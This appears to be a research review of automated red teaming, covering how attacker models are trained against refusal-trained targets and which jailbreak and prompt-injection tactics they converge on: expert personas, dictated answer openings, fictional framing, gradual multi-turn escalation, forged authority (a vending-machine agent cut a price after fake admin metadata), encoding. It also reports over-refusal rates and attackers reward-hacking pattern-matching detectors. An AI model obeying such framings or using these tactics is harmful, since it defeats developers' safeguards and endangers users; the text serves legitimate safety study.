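# What the strategies of automated attackers show about how safety training generalizes

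## Refusal training, jailbreaks and attacker models

Automated red teaming uses one language model to find inputs that make another, the target, misbehave. Developers use it mostly to learn whether a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests will still answer some of them. In much of this work, the attacking model learns by trial and error. It is rewarded each time the target misbehaves and gets little or no instruction about which approaches to use. Attackers trained this way tend to arrive at a few tactics. They set up a role-play, give the target or the person asking a professional identity, write the opening of the target's answer in advance, or state a falsehood as settled fact.

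Safety training uses a limited set of examples, so a tactic that keeps working might reveal a kind of input those examples didn't cover. It might also reflect only the attacking model's writing habits.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large body of writing (pretraining). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

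Refusal training usually happens in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations that pair a request with the reply the developer wants, which for a harmful request is a refusal. Preference training takes two replies to the same request and shifts the model toward the one that people, or another model, rated higher. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

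*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model family, through these stages. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Fine-tuning on demonstrations reduced the rate to 3.0% in the instruction-following branch, and it rose slightly to 3.9% after preference training and reinforcement learning.

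OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes another method, for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful but not trained for safety, puts the relevant safety policy into the prompt, and collects reasoning and answers that refer to the policy. It then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the model has to recall the policy from memory. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that has access to the policy. The rationale is that a model trained only on labeled examples has to infer the rule behind them, and may infer a poor one.

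Older refusal training sorts requests by the user's apparent intent, an approach that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show to be brittle in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for identical technical details about pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore switched to a reward based on the answer. Each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is, while a safe, partial reply can still earn a substantial reward. An attacker who avoids a refusal may therefore still fail, because a model trained this way may reply at length and leave out the harmful part.

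Whichever method a developer picks, the training examples cover only a small fraction of what people might ask. *STAR-1* (2025), a safety dataset for reasoning models, has about a thousand examples in eight categories of harm. Far larger datasets exist, but none can list every wording, setting and pretext for a harmful request. Refusal therefore has to generalize from a few examples of each harmful behavior, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*

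Refusal training often generalizes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier studies that found it carries over from English to other languages, but their own tests show that it often fails when requests are put in the past tense. They had a model recast 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, but it answered 88% of the recast ones within 20 tries. When they added past-tense refusals to the fine-tuning data of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success rate against it fell from 74% to zero. That model could evidently learn to refuse such questions, but its earlier training had not taught it to. The added training also raised its refusals of borderline but harmless requests from 3% to 22%.

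That side effect is called over-refusal, and it occurs when refusal generalizes to harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to harmless features of the harmful training samples, which the model learns to treat as cues for refusal. Ordinary database commands such as "drop" and "execute" can become such cues. The model therefore learns more than a list of examples but not exactly the intended rule, and its developers do not know in advance exactly which requests it will refuse.

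### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give help it was trained to refuse. In *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an attacker takes a prompt P that the model refuses and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. Most later work follows this formulation.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained. An injection is text in a low-trust place, such as a web page or a tool result, that makes a model act against its user or developer. It depends on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word a little more broadly, calling an injection "indirect" when the attack is in third-party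 content that an agent reads, and "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI trained on both kinds of injection and on jailbreaks, with roughly as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. In one test, GPT-Red sent a message to an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Fabricated metadata marked the message as coming from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an item to $0.50. The agent failed because it accepted an order from the wrong source. Refusal training on dangerous topics would not have helped, because changing prices is part of the agent's job and nothing in the request was dangerous.

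Much of the best evidence from 2026 concerns injection. It shows how attackers learn and which strategies they settle on, but it is only indirect evidence about refusal. A false claim of authority that misleads an agent about the source of an instruction may not get a chat model to explain something hazardous. Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning against both injection and jailbreaks, so a shared weakness is plausible, but injection results alone cannot establish one.

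### Attacker, target and judge

Automated red teaming of this kind goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022). They used one model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. When they trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

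The set-up has three parts, which Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) call the attacker, the target and the judge in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. Other groups call the attacker an investigator or red-teamer, and the target a victim or defender. The attacker model receives a harmful request as its goal and writes a prompt, which the target model answers. The judge, usually a third language model, scores the answer against the goal and sends the score back to the attacker.

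The score can go back in two ways. In the attacks that Panfilov and colleagues ran, it goes into the attacker's context along with the earlier prompts and answers, so the attacker revises its next prompt while its weights stay as they were. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, use it as a training reward. They adjust the attacker's weights so that high-scoring prompts become more likely, and leave the target and the judge untouched. The quantity they maximize is

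E[*S*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* is a prompt drawn from the attacker, *y* is the target's answer to it, and *S* is the judge's score from 0 to 100. Nothing in the expression refers to a tactic. If trained attackers converge on one anyway, the cause has to lie in the target, in the judge, or in the text the attacker was inclined to write from the start.

An attacker model has usually had refusal training too, which interferes with generating attacks. Panfilov and colleagues removed it by fine-tuning their attackers on close to 1,500 harmful examples, which takes little effort compared with a modern model's post-training.

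### How researchers count successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, for which the judge records a failure of the target. The number of tries can change it a great deal. Suppose there are ten harmful goals and two imaginary targets. Against target A, every try at every goal has a 10% chance of success. Against target B, two of the goals succumb to half of all tries and the other eight never do. The expected share of goals on which the attacker succeeds is then:

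| Tries allowed per goal | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Best of 5 | 41% | 19% |
| Best of 20 | 88% | 20% |

Targets A and B look identical when the attacker gets one try. With 20 tries, A has almost no defense left, while B's defense is sound except for two gaps.

An average success rate can hide large differences between goals. The past-tense attack on GPT-4o succeeded for 57% of goals on the first try and for 88% within 20 tries. If each try had had a 57% chance of working on every goal, three tries would have been enough to pass 90%. The attack must therefore have worked almost every time on some goals and rarely or never on others.

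A success rate can also combine the results of different attacks. Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, using 32 harmful prompts. The role-play attacks failed on every prompt, and the best single attack succeeded on 84%. At least one of the 28 attacks worked on each prompt, so the combined success rate was 100%.

Success rates in these papers also depend on the judge, the standard for success and the number of tries, so the same percentage means something quite different in each. GPT-4 was the judge for the 88% success rate on GPT-4o. When Llama-3 70B graded the same attack, the rate was 65%, and a simple rule-based check gave 73%. Burzyński and colleagues re-scored a sample of their results with other judge models and found that different judges agreed on pass or fail in 77.7% to 89.6% of cases, compared with 92.9% when the same judge graded twice.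 They also count an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion for technical detail, whereas Wei and colleagues accepted any on-topic reply. Panfilov and colleagues report the best of up to 25 tries, while Burzyński and colleagues mainly report the rate for a single try.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Why do jailbreaks work at all? Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, and most of the later literature still uses their terms.

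"Competing objectives" is the idea that the goals a model is trained on can conflict. Pretraining rewards the likely continuation of a text, instruction training rewards doing as the prompt asks, and refusal training rewards declining. A jailbreak can set the first two against the third. For example, a prompt can dictate a cheerful, compliant opening for the answer. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. On GPT-4 this worked for 22% of the harmful prompts. When the dictated opening was only a greeting, the rate was 6%, which suggests that the effect came mainly from the opening's content. A list of rules that excluded the usual phrases of refusal worked for 25% of the prompts, and a reversed version of the rules worked for none.

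Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can understand a kind of request that its refusal training does not cover. The standard example is a request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 in pretraining, which made it vulnerable to this attack, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts when they were encoded. The rate was 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that mostly could not read the encoded requests.

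If an attack works because safety training didn't cover it, adding the missing examples should fix the problem, as it did for past-tense requests. If it works because the model's objectives conflict, the problem should be harder to fix, and Wei and colleagues argued that neither more data nor larger models would remove it. But they also list role-play among the attacks that exploit competing objectives, and Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack they tried. It also refused a harmless request in the same format, so it may have learned only to refuse the format. Either way, the training examples made a larger difference than we would expect if the cause were conflicting objectives.

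So the terms are probably best read as describing two pressures that can act together. The most successful attack on GPT-4, with a 94% success rate, combined a dictated opening and restrictions on refusal with encoding and other techniques. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for both explanations was indirect, because they could only test closed models from the outside.

### Three readings of a recurring tactic

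Burzyński and colleagues trained separate attackers, with different random seeds and goals, against Google's open-weight model gemma-4-31b-it. In the successful prompts the researchers inspected, the attackers had often arrived at much the same approach, giving the target the role of an expert, professor or tutor and presenting the request as teaching or coursework. This result can be read in at least three ways.

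The tactic may work because of a specific gap in the target's safety training. Perhaps the safety data contained few refusals in academic settings, and the attackers found the omission. If so, the tactic should work less well against targets with different safety data, and adding a modest number of examples should close the gap.

The tactic may instead exploit a general weakness that current safety training leaves in almost all models, such as the conflict between following instructions and refusing. If so, the tactic should transfer widely between target models, and a developer who trains against it should soon see attackers exploit the same weakness with a different tactic.

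Attackers may also converge on a strategy because of their own training. Pretraining makes a model more likely to try some framings first, and reinforcement learning amplifies whichever ones earn a reward early. If so, the same attacker would use the same strategy against very different targets, while an attacker built on another base model might settle on a different strategy that works equally well. Burzyński and colleagues trained all their attackers from the same model, qwen3.5-9b, so the convergence they found cannot rule this out.

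These readings are compatible, and a study of target models shows how they can combine. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training twice to each of 75 small base models, then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same pattern of failures, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for pretraining runs on the same data that differed only in the random seed, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, for runs on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed.

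A gap can therefore be quite specific to one model even when no omission in the safety data explains it. But a correlation of 0.811 is high, and the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run of the same data. These models have a billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently. If larger models behave the same way, the top tactic against a given target may rank first because of random variation in one training run, even when it also works on nearly every other target.

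## How an attacker model learns its tactics

What a recurring tactic shows about the target depends partly on how the attacker came to use it and whether the reward ruled out easier tactics.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker is trained from beginning to end, and Burzyński and colleagues later adopted its framework. The attacker and the main target both start from Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The attacker receives an answer *y* and has to write a prompt that makes the target produce it. In some experiments, *y* is a passage of ordinary web text or a fixed harmful sentence, such as a threat. For harmful requests, *y* is an opening line in which the target agrees to help and announces what comes next.

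### Guessing the prompt from the answer

Finding a prompt that produces a given answer is much harder than running the target on a prompt to get its answer, because there are far too many possible prompts to search. Li and colleagues therefore take existing prompts, record the target's answer to each, and fine-tune the attacker to predict the prompt from the answer. Most of their attackers learned from 110,163 such pairs, with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT.

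After this stage the attacker writes prompts on the right subject, but they often fail. Li and colleagues had it write 25 candidate prompts for each answer and kept the one that made the answer most probable. Even so, it drew out only 2.6% of the fixed harmful sentences. Its success rate was higher on 50 harmful requests, at 42%, and the example they print is a role-play. The attacker had not yet received any reward, so it must have learned the role-play by imitation.

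WildChat may well include jailbreaks that people wrote. To check how much these mattered, Li and colleagues repeated the training on UltraChat, a wholly synthetic dataset. After the next stage, each attacker succeeded on all 50 requests against Llama-3.1 8B. When the researchers tried the prompts on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the WildChat attacker's prompts worked for 26% of the requests and the UltraChat attacker's for none. An attacker can evidently learn to beat its own target without human examples, though such examples may help it find attacks that work on other models.

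### Rewarding the prompts that work

The next stage rewards the attacker for results. Li and colleagues want it to maximize

E[log p_target(*y* | *x*)] + β₁ H(attacker) − β₂ H(attacker, target).

The first term, the reward, is the logarithm of the probability that the target gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. It is zero if the answer is certain and more negative the less likely the answer is. The second term is the attacker's entropy, the average of −log p_attacker(*x* | *y*), which grows as the attacker spreads its choices over more prompts. The third term is a penalty for unnatural text, the average of −log p_target(*x*), which is large when the target assigns the prompt a low probability. This penalty steers the attacker away from the easily detected gibberish that some older automated attacks produce. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency count.

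When both weights equal 1, the best possible attacker chooses each prompt in proportion to p_target(*x*) × p_target(*y* | *x*). By Bayes' rule, this means it samples prompts according to how plausibly they would have come before the answer. A tactic's frequency in its output would be informative because it would depend only on how natural the tactic is and how well it works, but real training falls well short of this optimum.

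Li and colleagues approximate the objective with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each answer, the attacker writes several prompts. The researchers compare them in pairs, and the prompt that makes the answer more probable wins. They then train the attacker to be more likely than its previous version to write the winning prompt and less likely to write the losing one. The updated attacker writes new prompts, and the process repeats up to 15 times in the jailbreak experiments.

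This raised the success rate on harmful requests from 42% to 98%. But it also reinforced tactics that succeeded early, and in some runs the attacker ended up mostly telling the target to repeat a given text. Standard DPO does little to prevent this because it ties β₁ to β₂, so researchers cannot increase the pressure for variety without also increasing the pressure for fluency.

### Penalizing what earlier rounds found

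To get other tactics, Li and colleagues train the attacker again from its imitation stage, with a changed reward:

reward = log p_target(*y* | *x*) − λ log p_earlier(*x* | *y*).

Here p_earlier is the average of the attackers from all earlier rounds, and λ equals β₁ − β₂. A prompt gains more from the second term when p_earlier is low, meaning the earlier attackers were unlikely to write it. Li and colleagues show that repeating this step amounts to applying the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956, to their full objective.

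Some illustrative numbers show the effect. Let λ be 0.5, and suppose that a prompt with a familiar tactic has a log-probability of −0.5 for the answer and −1 under the earlier attackers. A prompt with a new tactic has −1.2 and −6. The rewards are

familiar: −0.5 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.0

new: −1.2 − 0.5 × (−6) = 1.8

The new prompt earns a much higher reward, although the target would give the wanted answer only about 30% of the time, compared with 61% for the familiar one. With λ at 0.1, the familiar prompt would win, with a reward of −0.4 against −0.6. Li and colleagues used 0.5 for fixed sentences, 2.0 for harmful requests and 0.1 for the experiments in which a judge applied a written description of the behavior. The number of tactics an attacker appears to have learned therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of λ.

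The attackers from the later rounds were nearly as effective as the first, again with the best of 25 candidates:

| Training stage | Harmful requests | Fixed harmful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42% | 2.6% |
| Round 1 (DPO, no penalty) | 98% | 98.8% |
| Round 2 | 88% | 95.3% |
| Round 3 | 80% | 97.6% |
| Round 4 | 86% | 98.1% |
| All four rounds combined | 98% | 97.7% |

So the first tactic to emerge was one of many available. If Li and colleagues had stopped after one round, they would have seen the attacker succeed almost every time but learned little about the target's other weaknesses.

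However, the penalty applies to wording, so an attacker can sometimes avoid it by rewording the same tactic. For the fixed harmful sentences, entropy rose from 0.11 in the first round to 1.70 in the fourth, but the printed examples from all four rounds contain the sentence and order the target to repeat it, in increasingly garbled English. The penalty also works poorly when it is based on an attacker with very little variety, presumably because such an attacker assigns a low probability to anything but its usual phrasing, so a slight rewording avoids the penalty. Li and colleagues ran into this problem and based the penalty on an early version of each round's attacker, which used much the same approach with more varied wording.

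*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) changes the target during training and keeps the reward formula the same. The researchers periodically fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts that have worked so far, so that those prompts stop earning a reward, and reset the attacker to its starting state. They added this procedure to an existing method that already aimed for variety but, in the paper's examples, repeatedly produced requests for how to find somebody's home address. They then tested each method's prompts on a target fine-tuned to refuse the other's. The new method's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time and the old method's 0.07%, and the new method used 6% more computation. The reward came from a toxicity classifier that accepted any kind of harm, so the added variety may be as much in the topics as in the tactics.

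### When almost every attempt fails

Li and colleagues base their reward on the probability of a fixed answer. This probability shifts a little with every change to the prompt, even while the target would still refuse, so there is nearly always a better and a worse prompt to compare. But a fixed answer is a crude goal for a researcher who wants any detailed, correct answer to a harmful request. That researcher has to sample real answers and have a judge score them, and the scores no longer reflect small changes to the prompt.

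Burzyński and colleagues train their attacker with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each prompt's score with the average of its group, here usually 64 prompts. If the target refuses all 64, every score is zero and equal to the average, so the attacker learns nothing. This sparse-reward problem was severe for the behaviors in their main test. An attacker without reinforcement learning had failed to elicit any of them in about 5,100 tries each, although a version of the target with weakened refusals produced them readily.

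One remedy comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that profiles the lab, Transluce developed the propensity bound to search for rare behaviors, such as a model encouraging self-harm in response to an ordinary-seeming message. The idea is to take answers from a stand-in model *q* that shows the behavior often, then correct for how unlikely the real target would be to give them. The reward for a prompt is

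*w* *S*(*x*, *y*) + log p_target(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*), with *y* drawn from *q*,

where *S* is the judge's score and *w* its weight. Averaged over many answers, this quantity can never exceed log E[exp(*w* *S*(*x*, *y*))] with the answers drawn from the target itself, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Raising the reward therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for how strongly the real target shows the behavior.

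Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stand-in gives a perfect answer to each of two prompts, and that *S* is scaled so that a perfect score is 0. If the first answer is e⁴⁰ times less likely from the real target than from the stand-in, and the second e²⁵ times less likely, the rewards are −40 and −25. The target would refuse both prompts in practice, but the attacker still gets a higher reward for the second, which is closer to working. In the version that Burzyński and colleagues found most effective, an ordinary answer from the target is also scored, and the attacker gets whichever reward is larger, so real successes count as soon as they appear.

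Burzyński and colleagues propose a different remedy, a curriculum of target models. They fine-tune the target on 2,704 harmful and borderline requests paired with compliant answers, which almost removes its refusals. If *W*₀ stands for the original weights and Δ*W* for the change that this fine-tuning makes, each version of the target has the weights

*W*₀ + α Δ*W*.

Training begins at α = 1, where the target rarely refuses. Whenever a group of prompts reaches an average score of 60 out of 100, α falls by 0.2, until the attacker trains against the unmodified target at α = 0. Each new target refuses somewhat more than the last, but the attacker's current prompts still succeed often enough for it to keep learning.

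They compared both remedies with direct training on the unmodified target. In the table's first three rows, each attacker trained on one behavior, and the figures are averaged over four behaviors. In the last two rows, each attacker trained on eight behaviors together and was tested on 39 others. All figures are single-try success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Target | Trained on | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
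|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, reasoning off | one behavior | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemma, reasoning on | one behavior | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | one behavior | 4% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemma, reasoning off | eight behaviors | 7% | 60% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | eight behaviors | 56% | 63% | 54% |

With a single behavior, the curriculum had the highest average in all twelve combinations of behavior and target. Its results were still erratic. Against Gemma, its averages for individual behaviors ranged from under 1% to 50%, and some runs never succeeded. With eight behaviors, the propensity bound did better on both targets, and against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, even direct training worked about as well as the curriculum. Transluce explains results of this kind by arguing that a mixture of easy and hard behaviors forms a natural curriculum, because an attacker can learn on the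 easy ones what it needs for the hard ones.

The propensity bound's poor results on single behaviors surprised Burzyński and colleagues. The attacker's own safety training was part of the cause. In 40 of 48 single-behavior runs, the attacker never stopped refusing to write attacks, while every attacker trained on several behaviors eventually did. But when the researchers removed the refusals beforehand, only one of three runs succeeded, at a rate of 8%. The method also seems sensitive to its settings, so a better configuration might give different results. Of 17 combinations tried on one behavior, 15 had no success and only one had a substantial success rate, 20%.

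The curriculum can fail if its steps are too large. In all three test runs with only two steps, the attacker reached the unmodified target and then failed against it. An attacker trained this way might also keep using a tactic that worked on the weakened targets and never look for a better one. This did not happen in the one run that Burzyński and colleagues followed from stage to stage, where the prompts moved from openly adversarial scenarios to academic ones as the target's refusals returned. This is some evidence that the target's refusals, and not just the attacker's existing tendencies, shaped the final tactic.

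### What the judge lets through

The attacker can only learn tactics that earn a reward, and researchers use a good deal of judgment in deciding which ones do. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues reward the attacker for getting the target to produce an affirmative opening. A very direct way to score is to dictate this opening to the target, as the prompt in their printed example from the first round does. Because the target can produce the opening and follow it with nothing harmful, Li and colleagues added a judge that rates the whole answer from 1 to 10. It is instructed to give low ratings to answers that agree to help but supply nothing useful. This removes the attacker's incentive to settle for the opening alone, though it still has an incentive to dictate the opening.

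Burzyński and colleagues rule out the same tactic. A second judge reads the attacker's prompt, and the reward is zero if the prompt contains any part of the answer, including a sentence that begins it. The reward is also zero if the prompt asks for fiction, a joke or a parody, on the grounds that the result would not be real harmful information. The judge's instructions explicitly allow personas, however, and call them a legitimate means of persuasion. The expert and professor roles that kept recurring in this study therefore came from a search that gave no reward for two of the best-known alternatives. The absence of fictional framings and dictated openings doesn't show that Gemma resists them.

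The strict standard for the target's answer, which requires a real method and six kinds of practical detail, may also have led the attackers to favor coursework and teaching settings, where people expect thorough, step-by-step answers. Against Gemma with reasoning off, the curriculum attackers got at least one of the six kinds of detail on 90% to 98% of tries, depending on the behavior, but all six on only 0.4% to 50%. They could usually get past the refusal, so their main remaining problem was getting a thorough answer. If the judge had accepted any on-topic reply, they would have had less reason to use coursework and teaching settings.

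OpenAI's GPT-Red trained under other exclusions. In its jailbreak training, Wallace and colleagues rejected any attack that already contained disallowed text and asked only for a superficial transformation of it, such as a translation, because the user would learn nothing new. They also rejected attacks that didn't resemble a plausible user conversation, which probably excluded many of the long, artificial prompts that people have used as jailbreaks. Both rules make sense for a developer who wants to find realistic and serious failures. But they also mean that a tactic may be missing from GPT-Red's repertoire because the reward excluded it, rather than because the target resisted it.

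Researchers can also supply tactics directly. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used a large model to write suggestions for disguising a request, then added them to the attacker's instructions. Training raised the average success rate on familiar goals from 34% to 85%, and the successful attacks included role-play and elaborate instructions. But the attacker tended to use the suggestions, so the variety of its attacks came partly from the larger model.

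The same group found that the attacker's tactics depended on the source of the reward. In the main experiments, a language model judged each answer against a rubric written for the particular goal, and the researchers found little reward hacking, meaning prompts that score well without achieving the intended goal. In earlier trials, they had trained an attacker on a single goal, using the output of one of the automatic detectors in garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, directly as the reward. Those attacks were simpler and exploited the detector more often. Many of garak's detectors only search the answer for fixed patterns of text, so an attacker can earn the reward by making the pattern appear, without using a persona or a pretext.

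## The tactics that learned attackers arrive at

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 list the tactics that their automated attackers arrived at. Their terms differ, but most of the entries fit into six broad groups. An attacker can give someone an identity, claim a legitimate or fictional purpose, dictate part of the answer, state a falsehood or claim false authority, steer a conversation gradually, or disguise the wording. Identity tactics are the most common, with a clear case in four of the five lists. But the labels are imprecise, and some groups are missing from a list only because the attacker had no chance to use those tactics.

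Previous sections covered three of the studies. The attackers trained by Li and colleagues and by Burzyński and colleagues write a single prompt, while Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red mostly on injection. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) presents DialTree, an attacker trained to hold a conversation with its target. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, an injection system that learns by keeping written notes on what worked, without changing any model's weights.

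For contrast, the table also includes RAILS, from *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026). RAILS has no attacker model and swaps random pieces of text until the target is likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

| Study | Date | Attacker | Target while learning | Goal | Tactics | Who labeled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2025 | Llama-3.1 8B, trained | Llama-3.1 8B | Mostly refusal | Repetition, continuation, opening summaries; printed jailbreaks also use personas and dictated openings | Authors, from samples |
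| Guo and colleagues | October 2025 | Llama-3.1 8B, trained | Llama-3.2 1B | Refusal | Ten patterns, including fictional framing, gradual escalation and mixed languages | Authors, from conversations |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | January 2026 | Random search | Open chat models | Refusal | Strings of text fragments, not sorted into tactics | Not applicable |
| Wallace and colleagues | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, trained | Many GPT models | Mostly injection | Fake reasoning, system override, edge cases, constraint probing, format obfuscation, model weaknesses | Authors, from samples |
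| Wang and colleagues | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 with a strategy library | Two GPT and two Claude models | Injection | Seven strategies, mainly fabricated procedures and forged chat turns | A language model |
| Burzyński and colleagues | October 2026 | qwen3.5-9b, trained | gemma-4-31b-it | Refusal | Expert, professor or tutor roles; coursework, research or quality control | Authors, from samples |

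### Tactics that fit in one prompt

The tactics that Li and colleagues tie to particular rounds of training come from a test without refusals. The target was a base model, and the attacker had to write a prompt that would make it produce a given passage. The model had generated each passage earlier by continuing a snippet of web text. The first-round attacker told the model to repeat the passage, which exploits base models' tendency to repeat what they have just read. Once the reward penalized repetition, the second-round attacker put the relevant facts in a rough table. The third-round attacker wrote ordinary text that led naturally into the passage.

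Repetition, the first of these three tactics to appear, was also the most reliable. The average log-probability of the wanted passage was −0.92 in the first round, −1.41 in the second and −1.26 in the third (closer to zero is better). Repetition also had by far the lowest entropy, 0.40 against 2.58 and 1.66, presumably because there are few ways to ask for a repetition and many texts that could come before a passage. An attacker rewarded only for success would have had no reason to try the other two tactics.

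The study includes one prompt from each stage for harmful requests. In every round of preference training, the attacker succeeded on at least 80% of these goals with the best of 25 prompts.

| Training stage | What the printed prompt does | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Casts the target as a criminal who works without restrictions | 0.33 |
| Round 1 | Casts the target as a criminal and dictates the opening of the answer | 0.30 |
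| Round 2 | Casts the target as a ruthless character who obeys every order, and forbids caveats | 0.29 |
| Round 3 | Asks for one short example in a fixed format, in garbled English | 0.39 |
| Round 4 | Asks for a one-sentence example of bad advice and dictates the sentence | 0.55 |
| All four rounds pooled | | 2.08 |

These rounds don't each introduce a new tactic. The persona appears in the imitation stage and remains in round 2, and dictated wording returns in round 4 even though the earlier rounds should have made it less rewarding. With only one printed prompt per round, we also can't tell how common each tactic was.

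Pooling the rounds raised the entropy to 2.08, so the four attackers must have written quite different prompts. But entropy can rise even when attackers only reword one tactic, as it did for the fixed harmful sentences. The measure is also inconsistent between the two tests. In the base-model test, the pooled figure of 1.43 is exactly the average of the four rounds, so it doesn't measure how much the rounds differ.

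It would be more telling if different rounds succeeded on different goals. Li and colleagues looked for this in a third test, where the attacker had to get the target to support a common misconception. A single round succeeded on about 84% of the misconceptions, and three rounds together succeeded on 93%. They take this as a sign that different tactics suit different goals. That may be right, but some of the gain probably came from extra tries, since the three rounds together had 75 tries per goal and a single round had 25.

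The roles in the prompts that Burzyński and colleagues inspected were respectable, such as a senior researcher or a tutor, and usually came with a reason for wanting a thorough answer, like coursework, academic research or quality control. These roles and the criminal personas above both belong under "identity", but a prompt with a criminal persona openly tells the target to drop its rules, whereas a professor might plausibly be allowed to answer. Training against one kind of role would therefore not necessarily cover the other.

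### Tactics that need a conversation

DialTree can adapt its messages to the target's answers. At each turn, it writes four alternative versions of its private reasoning and message. The target answers each version, so the conversation branches, for up to five turns. Guo and colleagues drop messages that are malformed or off topic and keep only a limited number of branches. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if a safety classifier judges any of the target's answers harmful, and 0 otherwise. Before training with this reward, the attacker learned to imitate 397 example conversations.

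The researchers then tested DialTree on 200 harmful goals against 12 models it had not trained against. With one conversation of up to five turns per goal, it succeeded 81.5% of the time on average. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4o, the judge, gave it the highest harm score.

From the resulting conversations, Guo and colleagues identified ten patterns by hand. Four of them build up to the harmful answer bit by bit:

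- starting with harmless background and asking for more and more specific details
- asking for whatever is still missing, one piece at a time
- asking the target to keep improving a borderline answer
- getting the names of tools first, then asking for a scenario that combines them

Two others rely on a claimed purpose. The attacker presents the request as fiction or education, or scatters words like "fictional" through it so that the target repeats them while giving real information. The remaining four are more varied: turning a description of a risk into a list of steps, using fiction to justify inventing private details about real people, mixing languages, and acting disappointed so that the target tries to please.

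In all three conversations that the study prints at length, the attacker claims a purpose and gradually steers the target. It poses as a fiction writer in two of them and as a university researcher in the third, then asks for more detail at every turn. In one, the target refuses the first message outright. The attacker keeps the same story, asks a much more general question, and works back to the original request by the fourth turn.

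The target gave a fully harmful answer at the first turn in 26.1% of conversations and at the fourth turn in 60%, after which the rate leveled off. Because later messages succeeded more often than the first, a conversation helps the attacker beyond allowing five tries. But a target that has given one harmful answer may be more likely to give another, which would raise the later rates even if the attacker weren't gradually steering it. Steering also can't explain the quarter of conversations that succeeded at the first turn.

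Guo and colleagues describe the patterns as new because they go beyond the 397 examples. This is a fairly weak kind of novelty, since the attacker started as an ordinary Llama model, whose pretraining data would have included text about fictional framing and similar tricks.

### Tactics for prompt injection

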